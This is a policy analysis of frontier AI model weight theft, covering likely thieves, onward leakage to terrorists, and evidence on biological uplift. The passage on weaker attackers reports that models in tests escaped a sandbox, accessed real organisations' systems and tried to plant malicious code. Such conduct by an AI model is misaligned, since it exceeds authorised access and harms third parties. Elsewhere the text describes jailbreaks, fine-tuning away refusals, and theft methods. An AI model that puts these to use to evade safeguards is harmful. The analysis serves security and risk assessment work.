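# Who Steals AI Model Weights and Who Would Use Them for Mass Killing: Judging the Gap

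## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. RAND, an American research organisation, describes weights as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities, and calls a model "frontier" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. The weights of a frontier model fill several terabytes, which is a lot to move across a network unnoticed. But they are still only files, and a copy works as well as the original. Anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

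AI companies fear the theft of model weights partly because a capable model might help someone kill very large numbers of people, chiefly with a biological or chemical weapon. The intelligence services of powerful states are best able to steal weights, but terrorist groups and lone attackers cause the most worry as users of such weapons. How much a theft by an intelligence service raises the danger from terrorists depends on whether the stolen copy ever reaches them.

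### Why safeguards depend on keeping the weights

An ordinary user never touches the weights. The user types a request, the request travels to computers that the developer controls, the model produces an answer there, and the answer travels back. Since all of this happens on machines under its control, the developer can put checks around the model. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set out four layers of them:

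- controls on who gets which kind of access
- classifiers, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers as they appear and block the dangerous ones
- slower monitoring after the event
- a procedure for finding and closing jailbreaks, the tricks of wording that get a model to do what its training taught it to refuse

These checks are separate from the model, which can run without them. Anthropic's Mythos 5, open only to invited customers, and its Fable 5, on general release, have identical weights. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the difference is that the classifiers around Fable 5 block more. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, by accident, the company's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April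 2026. Roughly 50,000 people held 133 million exchanges with the models on those platforms, and nothing in the models' behaviour revealed that the classifiers were off. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

Refusals, by contrast, are trained into the weights, so a stolen copy still has them. A determined holder can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of the behaviour the holder wants. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a brief overview of thieves' motives, lists this among the reasons to steal and gives bioterrorism as one possible use of the result. Refusals are fragile even without fine-tuning. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that widely known jailbreaks defeat the refusals of most current models when no classifier is in place. Anthropic had also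 removed some material from the training data of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, to make it less dangerous, but thought it plausible that a sophisticated thief could undo this too by fine-tuning.

A safeguard-free copy is one whose holder has removed these measures or never installed them. It appeals to a weapon-maker mostly because it stays available. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months to get through a biological weapons project, and jailbreaks are a poor way to do this. The company earlier forecast that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in five to ten, and most of the jailbreaks it has since found seem to make the model's answers worse. Anthropic can also patch a jailbreak, close an account or search months of requests for a pattern that no single request reveals, but it can do none of this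 to a copy on somebody else's computers. The safety standard that Anthropic brought into force in May 2025 therefore combines filters on what the model may say with security to keep non-state thieves away from the weights.

The point about long projects is open to dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, argues that an attacker may be stuck at one step, so a single exchange could provide substantial uplift (how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it). If that is right, a jailbreak that works for an afternoon would be enough, so jailbreaks are more dangerous than Anthropic supposes and a stolen copy has less of an advantage over them.

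### The thieves and the misusers

Anthropic says its weight security aims to keep out most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It leaves out of scope any state programme that specifically targets the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders with lasting access to the systems that handle weights. According to the blog post, Anthropic again excluded states and sophisticated insiders in August 2026 and added that no frontier developer is yet secure against them. The critical essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes an earlier version of the company's policy that names terrorist organisations among the thieves the security measures should stop.

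The feared users of stolen weights look quite different from the thieves who are hard to stop. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic worries about individuals or groups "with relatively modest resources" who attempt mass murder. Security measures therefore work best against the users Anthropic fears most and worst against governments, many of which could make known weapons without a model's help. Mowshowitz objects to relying too heavily on that last point, because making a task much easier matters even for those who could already do it.

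The mismatch is also incomplete. For novel weapons, Anthropic worries about moderately well-resourced programmes and cites credible evidence that secret ones exist. A state could then both steal the weights and make the weapon, without having to pass a copy to anyone else.

The risk of terrorism, however, depends mainly on whether the stolen weights pass to others. The danger that theft adds is roughly the product of three things: the chance that someone steals the weights, the chance that a copy reaches people who would use it for mass killing and are able to run it, and the additional harm they could then do. If stolen copies never reach such people, even a certain theft adds almost nothing to the risk of terrorism, however much it harms the developer or helps the thief's own armed forces. If a thief puts the files on the internet, every group with the skill and the computers to run them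 gets access at once, and nobody can take that access away. Anthropic argued in July 2026 that biology may favour the attacker, because a sufficiently capable model might make it quick to weaponise a pandemic-level virus from widely available materials, while defence against that virus takes years. If that is right, a single leak could do great harm.

The additional harm depends on what else the misuser could have used. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models keep improving. Banerjee points out that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, stolen frontier weights add little to what a misuser could already do. A stolen copy's useful life therefore ends when openly available models become as capable. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, can shorten that life by copying part of a model's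 ability without any theft of weights. The main reason to prevent distillation, which Mowshowitz gives, is that the new model may have the original's dangerous abilities without any of its safeguards.

### Two published forms of the threat

In its February report Anthropic lists eight ways in which an attacker of modest means might obtain lasting help from one of its models. It considers a publicly known jailbreak the most likely. Two of the others involve stolen weights:

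- **Variant 5:** the attacker steals the weights and runs a private copy without the safeguards.
- **Variant 6:** someone steals the weights and makes a safeguard-free version relatively widely available, and the attacker uses that version.

Anthropic believes both are unlikely. Its reason for variant 5 is that most attackers would find the weights very hard to steal. This is persuasive because variant 5 requires one group to have both the wish to commit mass murder and the skill to steal from a frontier developer. It would be less persuasive if AI-assisted hacking let weak groups steal weights. Banerjee thinks that very unlikely, and would be unconcerned even if it happened, because states would still be the more frightening thieves. For terrorism, however, weak but murderous groups would be more frightening than states, because they would not need a state if they could steal the weights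 themselves.

Anthropic again cites the difficulty of theft against variant 6, and adds that the thief would have to make the model generally available without the company noticing and shutting it down. The difficulty of theft matters much less here because variant 6 does not require the thief to also be the user, so the thief can be the kind of intelligence service that Anthropic does not claim to keep out. The argument therefore depends mostly on detection and shutdown. Detection seems feasible. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to react to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious model. Shutdown is harder. If someone runs the copy as an online service, Anthropic could ask the host to switch off the server, but that would not stop strangers who had already downloaded the files. Anthropic withheld part of its reasoning on this point for public safety,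 so its full argument may be better than the published one.

Motive is a stronger reason to doubt variant 6. In a self-described hastily written post, Banerjee notes that a state that published a stolen American model would face diplomatic consequences for revealing the theft. Hacktivists might publish out of conviction, but Anthropic's security should stop them from stealing the model.

A private copy of the weights can reach other people without becoming widely available. An officer might sell the files to one buyer, or a contractor might take them home and lose control of them. Anthropic might never notice. Neither case fits variant 5, which requires the attacker to have stolen the weights from Anthropic, or variant 6, which requires someone to have made the model generally available. No published variant describes these quiet transfers, though Anthropic may have considered them in variant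 7, which it redacted entirely.

The paper's discussion of a black market in jailbreaks comes closest to an answer. It argues that the seller would need a small set of discreet customers, that the would-be attacker would have to be one of them, and that the purchase itself would risk detection. All of this also applies to stolen weights. But stolen weights would keep their value longer, because Anthropic can patch a jailbreak once it learns of it and can't patch a stolen copy of the weights.

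The same gap appears in Anthropic's recommendations to its industry. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats theft of weights as a route to harm from both known and novel weapons. For known weapons, it recommends that a developer argue convincingly that neither its products nor stolen weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require precautions against "opportunistic theft". For novel weapons, it expects security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. Matching security to the misuser's capabilities makes sense when the misuser is also the thief, but it gives no protection when a state steals the weights and then loses them.

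### The order of judgement

The simplest way to judge the danger is to follow a stolen copy of the weights from the developer to the person who might misuse it, and ask at each stage what would have to happen next.

1. Which thieves could take the weights from a developer with today's security?
2. Who attempts mass killing, and how much uplift would a model give them?
3. Would a state that held a copy use it for this purpose, or give it to a group that would?
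4. By what other routes might a copy travel? This is onward leakage, and it includes sale, a further theft, defection and publication. Leaks straight from the company, with no state involved, need the same scrutiny.
5. Could the recipient get the model running, and get real help from it, within its useful life?
6. What do the answers come to when combined into an estimate?
7. Which security measures would reduce that estimate most?

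The answers will change over time, sometimes because of the defences themselves. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* warns that stricter customer checks, limits on customers' right to have no records kept, and defences against distillation all make theft more attractive by comparison, because each closes off another way to get at a model's abilities.

Most mistakes on this subject come from skipping some of these steps. A common one is to assume that a stolen model is already in terrorist hands. This is easy to do when possible thieves are listed together, as in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, which names opportunistic criminals, terrorist groups and well-resourced state operations in one sentence. An intelligence service that steals a model has one copy and strong reasons to keep quiet about it. A terrorist would still have to obtain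 that copy, run it and turn its advice into a working weapon.

The opposite error is to treat a model stolen by a state as contained, when a copy can escape without any decision by the government. A government probably gains little by publishing a stolen model or giving it to terrorists. But to benefit from the model, it has to put it on computers and let people use it, including its own hackers and perhaps contractors or engineers at domestic AI companies. Any of them with access to the files might copy them, and the state might not find out, because copying leaves the original in place.

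## Who can steal frontier model weights

The likelihood of a theft depends on the attacker's skill and the developer's defences. Both are usually measured against RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which draws on interviews with more than 30 security specialists, government officials and AI company staff. The report sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop attacks in the class with the same number.

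### The scale of attackers

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 likely stops amateurs |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 likely stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
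| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | SL3 likely stops syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 likely stops most standard operations by leading agencies |
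| OC5 | 1,000 specialists whose methods are years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their few highest priorities | SL5 could plausibly stop most of these operations |

RAND classifies operations rather than organisations, so one intelligence service can appear in several classes. An attack's class depends on how many people work on it, for how long and with how much money, and on what the attacker already has. A million dollars buys a criminal gang much less than it buys an intelligence service, because the service has spent years building tools it can reuse at little extra cost. A single employee belongs in OC3 alongside a ten-person gang because the employee can already log in. If an intelligence service recruits that employee, the attack fits better in OC4 or OC5, because it combines the employee's access with the service's tools.

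States differ in their ability to steal weights. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 operations only a handful of times. Many other governments could manage OC4 at best. A government capable of OC5 operations would use one against an AI developer only if it ranked the weights among its most important targets. Some may well do so. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), US officials have revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic both developed software that can break certain encryption standards used in finance and national security.

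RAND mostly considered theft by a foreign government acting in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government were willing to hack or raid companies on its soil.

### What the ratings measure

RAND lists 38 methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, from deceptive emails to an armed break-in. With the help of the experts, the researchers scored every method for every attacker class. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. Three examples show how the scores vary:

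| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing an employee or otherwise winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired as an employee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to its maker) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A crime syndicate can bribe an insider almost as well as a state can, but only a state has much chance of getting its own agent hired.

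The full table gives some support to the idea that only states can steal weights, but less than one might expect. Amateurs score 4 or more on none of the 38 methods, and lone professionals on two. The number rises to 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5. By this count, a state's routine operations (OC4) are closer to those of a good criminal group (OC3) than to the same state's best work (OC5).

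Each score is the chance of completing one useful step, not of stealing the weights, which usually takes several steps. An attacker who needs three steps and has a 70 per cent chance at each has about a 34 per cent chance of completing all three. The scores also assume that the victim is an average technology company at SL1, which the leading AI developers are not. Each OC3 score describes the member of that mixed class who is best at the method, so no single gang or employee is good at all 13 methods.

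Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt on a developer had a 10 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because both sides learn from failures, but a state that can run 100 such operations a year can keep trying after many failures. A criminal group that has spent months and most of its money on one attempt probably can't try again.

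### Where protection stands

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic reportedly objected that the assessors had no access to its systems. Without access, assessors could miss both gaps and defences, so the true level might be lower or higher than their rating.

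Even so, the objection does not answer the main criticism of the companies, because Anthropic itself does not claim to stop capable states. Its August 2026 risk report leaves out of scope states that use novel chains of zero-days, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. This exclusion is wide, since a state that badly wanted the weights would probably have several zero-days to combine. RAND gives even a routine state operation the top score for finding and exploiting a single one.

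Whether a developer is at SL3 or just below it matters a great deal for the risk of terrorism, because RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, the class that SL3 should stop. A developer just below SL3 may not reliably stop them, or criminals who might sell them the weights. Anthropic's confidence that would-be mass murderers could not themselves steal its weights depends on its defences against non-state attackers being as good as it believes.

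Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including two-person approval for access, hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts, and limits on how fast data can leave its network. Weight files are large, so limiting transfer speed makes them slow to steal. At one megabyte per second, for example, a thief would have to go unnoticed for about 35 days to copy three terabytes. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well Anthropic's limits work, because the company redacted caveats on six of the ten controls.

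Even a developer that has fully reached a security level has no guarantee that its weights are safe. RAND (2024) calls its lists of measures neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and its definitions are more cautious at higher levels. An SL3 system can "likely" stop its class of attacker, while for an SL5 system one could "plausibly" claim that it stops most of them. If a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a less secure server, an attacker can also take that copy and ignore the well-defended one. Controls that exist on paper can also fail to operate. Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months, and the setting that had switched them off had also switched off the logging of their warnings. That failure did not involve weight security, but a control on weights could also fail without anyone noticing.

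The experts agreed least about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, but that design does not protect the weights companies are using now.

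### Criminals, corporate spies and recruited employees

Criminal groups with no state backing can steal valuable files from companies that spend heavily on security. RAND's examples of severe breaches at such companies include the 2022 theft of Microsoft source code by the criminal hacking group Lapsus$. Source code is easier to steal than a frontier model's weights, because it is much smaller and many more employees need it.

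A more recent incident came closer to a frontier model. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to its models, according to the blog post. The key worked for models including Mythos Preview, which was accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. Anthropic could revoke the contractors' access to the restricted model, but it could not have recalled a stolen copy. Still, they gained that access without a state's resources, and two weeks might have been useful to someone who wanted help with a weapon.

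Corporate spies have a motive to steal weights, since a frontier model costs a great deal to train, but they may prefer to steal ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the techniques that developers use to improve their models. From 2012 to 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. A spy can learn such a technique from a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, without moving terabytes of files. A rival with its own data centres can then use it to train better models for years, but a terrorist group has no means of training a frontier model. Much corporate espionage against AI developers therefore adds little to the risk of mass killing, even when it does the victim serious commercial damage.

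Employees are a bigger problem because they are already inside the organization. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but disagreed on how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

States can pay or threaten a lab's employees, or get their own people hired. Anthropic said in a November 2026 stock market filing that people using false identities had already applied for jobs there and that it expected more (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). A false identity does not prove that a state is involved, since some applicants may only want the salary. Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

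The companies are behaving as if the threat is real. Anthropic has recruited people from the US intelligence community to monitor its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, made an FBI veteran its head of corporate security, and closed off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles. Constantin also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building where its most advanced AI team works.

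Vetting will probably catch some planted applicants, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider such people hard to detect. The 20 specialists they consulted were more worried about human intelligence operations than about any other threat to a developer's techniques. That ranking applies only partly to weights, because an employee can memorize a technique but would have to copy very large files to take the weights, past controls designed to detect such copying. Even an insider working for a state might therefore need the state's hackers as well. Without that help, an insider would have to defeat the controls alone, which few could do unless they had helped to build them.

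States are therefore the only attackers likely to steal a leading developer's weights if they keep trying. A criminal group or an employee might occasionally succeed because the developer made an unusual mistake or because they had unusually good access.

### How AI moves weaker attackers up the scale

RAND's scores date from 2024, and some of those for weak attackers are now probably too low. RAND gave a lone professional a 20 to 40 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day, and an amateur at most 20 per cent. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had found a zero-day without a human hacker, used it to escape from an isolated test environment, and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched the records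 of its own tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs the models acted against real targets on the internet, as the blog post on Anthropic's August report describes. In the most serious case, a model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source software project, a type of attack for which RAND had given amateurs the lowest score. The model was skilled enough to attempt this difficult attack, but it carelessly picked the wrong project.

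Both sets of incidents involved models in tests, some with their safeguards removed. Ordinary customers do not get that kind of access, but the blogger considers GLM 5.3, an openly available model, equally capable. If that is right, a weak attacker can already get much of this ability without stealing anything.

Attackers outside the laboratory are using AI too. In a threat intelligence report from September, Anthropic (2026) describes AI systems that automate each stage of a cyberattack, run by operators ranging from state services to lone individuals. It expects more attackers of every kind to adopt them. In Anthropic's data on 832 accounts, the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to the blog Virtual Uncle. This is weak evidence that the two groups have become equally dangerous, because an attacker can use many techniques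 badly, and the most skilled attackers may have escaped Anthropic's notice.

AI helps much less with the other capabilities that put an attacker in OC4 or OC5. It can't give a gang an officer under diplomatic cover, a tap on a telephone network or years of hidden access to a supplier. Developers can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Most likely, many more attackers will gain OC3 hacking skills, while few or none will reach OC5. Even that is a serious problem for developers who barely meet SL3, if they meet it at all. In a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, published by the think tank IFP, the people behind RAND's scale also expect AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources.

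### Why closing other routes makes theft more attractive

Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow, partly because of its own precautions. Customer checks, longer record-keeping and defences against distillation make theft more attractive compared with the alternatives, although they do not make the weights easier to steal.

Anthropic gives two further reasons to expect the problem to get worse. Developers keep adding data centres from different providers, and some are less secure than others. Models are also improving faster than defences, which helps attackers who use the models.

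The argument about incentives is sound, but it applies only to those with a realistic chance of stealing the weights. A lone attacker who loses access to a jailbreak still can't break into Anthropic, but a state or a well-funded rival might well respond by trying to steal the weights. Tighter controls on ordinary access could therefore reduce direct misuse by terrorists while making a state more likely to obtain a copy, which could then leak. This effect is probably modest so far, since Anthropic describes its defences against distillation as "not yet highly robust", and a rival that can still copy much of a model's ability through its outputs has less reason to steal the weights.

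### Whether it has already happened

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. RAND counts one definite and one debatable leak of a model that was then among the best in the world, from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. In both cases, the developer had shared the model with outsiders and someone passed it on, so neither leak involved a break-in by an intelligence service.

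This clean record is weak evidence about states. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Victims may also stay silent, and outsiders would have little to notice if a state used stolen weights only inside its own agencies.

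The record is more informative about criminals than about intelligence services. A gang that stole a frontier model would want to make money from it, by demanding a ransom from the developer or selling it. Either way, the gang would have to tell somebody about the theft, and a sale could bring the model to investigators' attention. A criminal theft could still have stayed secret, particularly if the developer paid the ransom, but it would be harder to hide for long than a theft by an intelligence service.

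## Who attempts mass killing, and what a model would add

Few people have tried to kill on a large scale with biological or chemical weapons, and most of them failed before doing much harm.

### The record of attempts

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps a database of ideologically motivated groups and individuals who pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) counts 593 events from 1990 to 2024, including plots that never became attacks. In 284 of them, someone carried out or attempted an attack. More than four in five of these involved a chemical, and only 28 involved a biological agent. Since 2011, every biological attack in the database has involved a toxin, which is a poison produced by a living organism and can't spread from person to person.

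The attacks killed at least 546 people, or about two per attack, and Binder could confirm deaths in only 65 attacks. The real toll is probably higher, because public sources give no death count for 28 attacks. The number of events has mostly fallen since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten.

The database is an imperfect guide to mass murder. At least 43 per cent of the attacks happened during an insurgency, so many were probably acts of war rather than attempts to kill as many civilians as possible. It also uses only public sources, so it misses any plots that governments stopped and kept secret.

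Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, ran the largest known biological weapons programme not run by a state. The cult had more than $1 billion in assets and 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, according to *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a preliminary staff report for the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It recruited scientists in Japan and Russia to develop weapons. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, only about a dozen members of its inner circle carried out its crimes. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral work in virology but had little practical experience with bacteria.

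Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly sprayed what it believed were deadly biological agents in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, no one fell ill, not even cult members who accidentally inhaled the material. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous strain and would probably have failed at later steps even if it had. He blames the cult's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more careful group might do better.

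Aum did much more harm with sarin, a nerve agent. It killed eight people and injured 140 in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. In March 1995 it killed 13 and injured more than 5,800 on the Tokyo subway, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*. A fourteenth victim died in 2020, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*.

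For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former leaders of the cult to find out why its chemical work went better than its biological work. Danzig says in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes skill that comes only from practice. Police did little to hinder either programme. They took samples after neighbours complained about the smell of one release, but nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack.

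Other groups had less ambition or less success. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town with salmonella, hoping to keep voters away from a local election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s. It may have developed workable chemical devices, but it has never shown a serious ability to use such weapons, according to *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026). The mustard gas that Islamic State made was weak, even though the group governed millions of people at its height.

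People acting alone account for about 14 per cent of the events in START's database. START also lists 541 identified individuals, including ordinary criminals, who used or sought such weapons. Twelve of them, acting alone, each killed five or more people, 203 in total. All twelve had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Sophisticated biological work is much rarer, and Binder finds it only among criminals with inside access. According to the FBI, the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 also came from an insider, a government scientist.

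Lack of skill seems to have stopped more of these people than anything else. Binder finds that most had little chemical or biological experience, including many whose attacks succeeded. Police also broke up some plots, and other plotters chose an easier weapon. Plotters are known to have abandoned 32 plots, 12 of which led to a later plot with conventional weapons. One British couple, for example, gave up on a poison in 2016 and tried to build a bomb.

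### How analysts turn capability into risk

A model that answers hard questions about biology is dangerous only to the extent that it changes what attackers do. Analysts therefore split the risk into parts and ask which of them the model would affect. The formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) is:

Risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attacks that people attempt each year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the expected harm from a success. An attacker has to complete several stages in turn, so P is the product of the chances of success at each stage. Modest help at every stage can therefore raise P more than complete help with one stage. With five stages and a 50 per cent chance at each, P is about 3 per cent. If a model raises the chance at one stage to 100 per cent, P doubles to 6 per cent. If it raises the chance at all five stages to 70 per cent, P reaches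 17 per cent.

Some stages can be completed in more than one way, so a simple product makes P too low. An attacker with two independent routes through a stage, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, has a 75 per cent chance of completing it. A model could raise P by suggesting a second route, even without improving the first.

The number of attempts and their success rate need not change together. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how wars between smaller powers might increase catastrophic terrorism, partly by spreading AI capabilities. It assesses that this spread would be unlikely to increase the number of attempts but highly likely to increase their success rate.

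Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts numbers on one threat: a lone attacker or very small group that engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti wrote the report at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. The model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
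- the share of those who could also manage the practical side, such as avoiding detection
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths in such an epidemic

Righetti then asks what would change if a future AI passed two tests. In a randomised trial, it would have to raise the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points. It would also have to help people write attack plans that a panel of security experts rated satisfactory. The main assumptions are:

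| Group | People worldwide | Could make a virus: now | Could make a virus: with AI | Would try each year, per million: now | Would try each year, per million: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bachelor's degrees in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

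With this AI, and no new precautions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. This is an average, since nearly every year would have no such epidemic, but a single one could kill between 100,000 and 10 million people. The number of people able to carry out such an attack grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people have no doctorate in biology, and Righetti assumes that people without one are much less likely to try.

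The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the yearly chance with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower figures. Their median estimate rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because they were reviewing Righetti's model and had little additional data. Experts disagree most about how many people would try and how many could succeed in the laboratory, and trials can help answer only the second question.

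### What the trials found

Hooker and other researchers reviewed the available studies in December 2024 and concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate biological risk. They also found that many of the studies were speculative or used weak methods. Experiments that compare people with and without access to a model give more direct evidence. Most early experiments tested only written planning or information searches, and the few trials of laboratory work were small.

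Anthropic also tested planning by having participants write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude Opus 4 and some without a model. Those with the model scored 63 per cent on average, 2.53 times the control group's 25 per cent. But every plan still had critical failures, and even one fatal mistake may make a plan useless unless its author can find and fix it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Without being taught how, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. Seventy-six could use only the internet,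 and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' classifiers were off, so the second group had help similar to what a thief would get from a stolen copy that still had its trained refusals.

Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. Of the people with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, though this difference could also be chance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have reduced success or more than doubled it.

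The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes on tasks that required analysing genetic sequences. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them.

This result does not meet Righetti's first test, which requires a rise of ten percentage points, but it does not quite rule out such a rise. With so few successes, the trial is statistically compatible with AI making completion of the core tasks 2.62 times as likely. That would raise the control group's rate from 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent, an increase of just over ten points. The true effect is probably much smaller, but it would take a larger trial to show that.

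The trial made some things easier than they would be for a terrorist. Participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to work in secret, and 84 per cent attended at least 35 sessions. Righetti expects attackers to give up much sooner, and estimates that only about a third of those who put in one month of work would continue for three months. But a determined attacker could work for much longer than eight weeks, and might start with more training than an undergraduate.

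The age of the models is a bigger reason for caution. Both trials used models from 2025, and the developers have since released several more capable generations. Better models are likely to make fewer errors in analysing sequences. Users' hands-on skill may improve less, because a model can describe a movement but can't make it for them. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that automated laboratories and DNA synthesis may turn some physical obstacles into information problems, which AI can help to solve.

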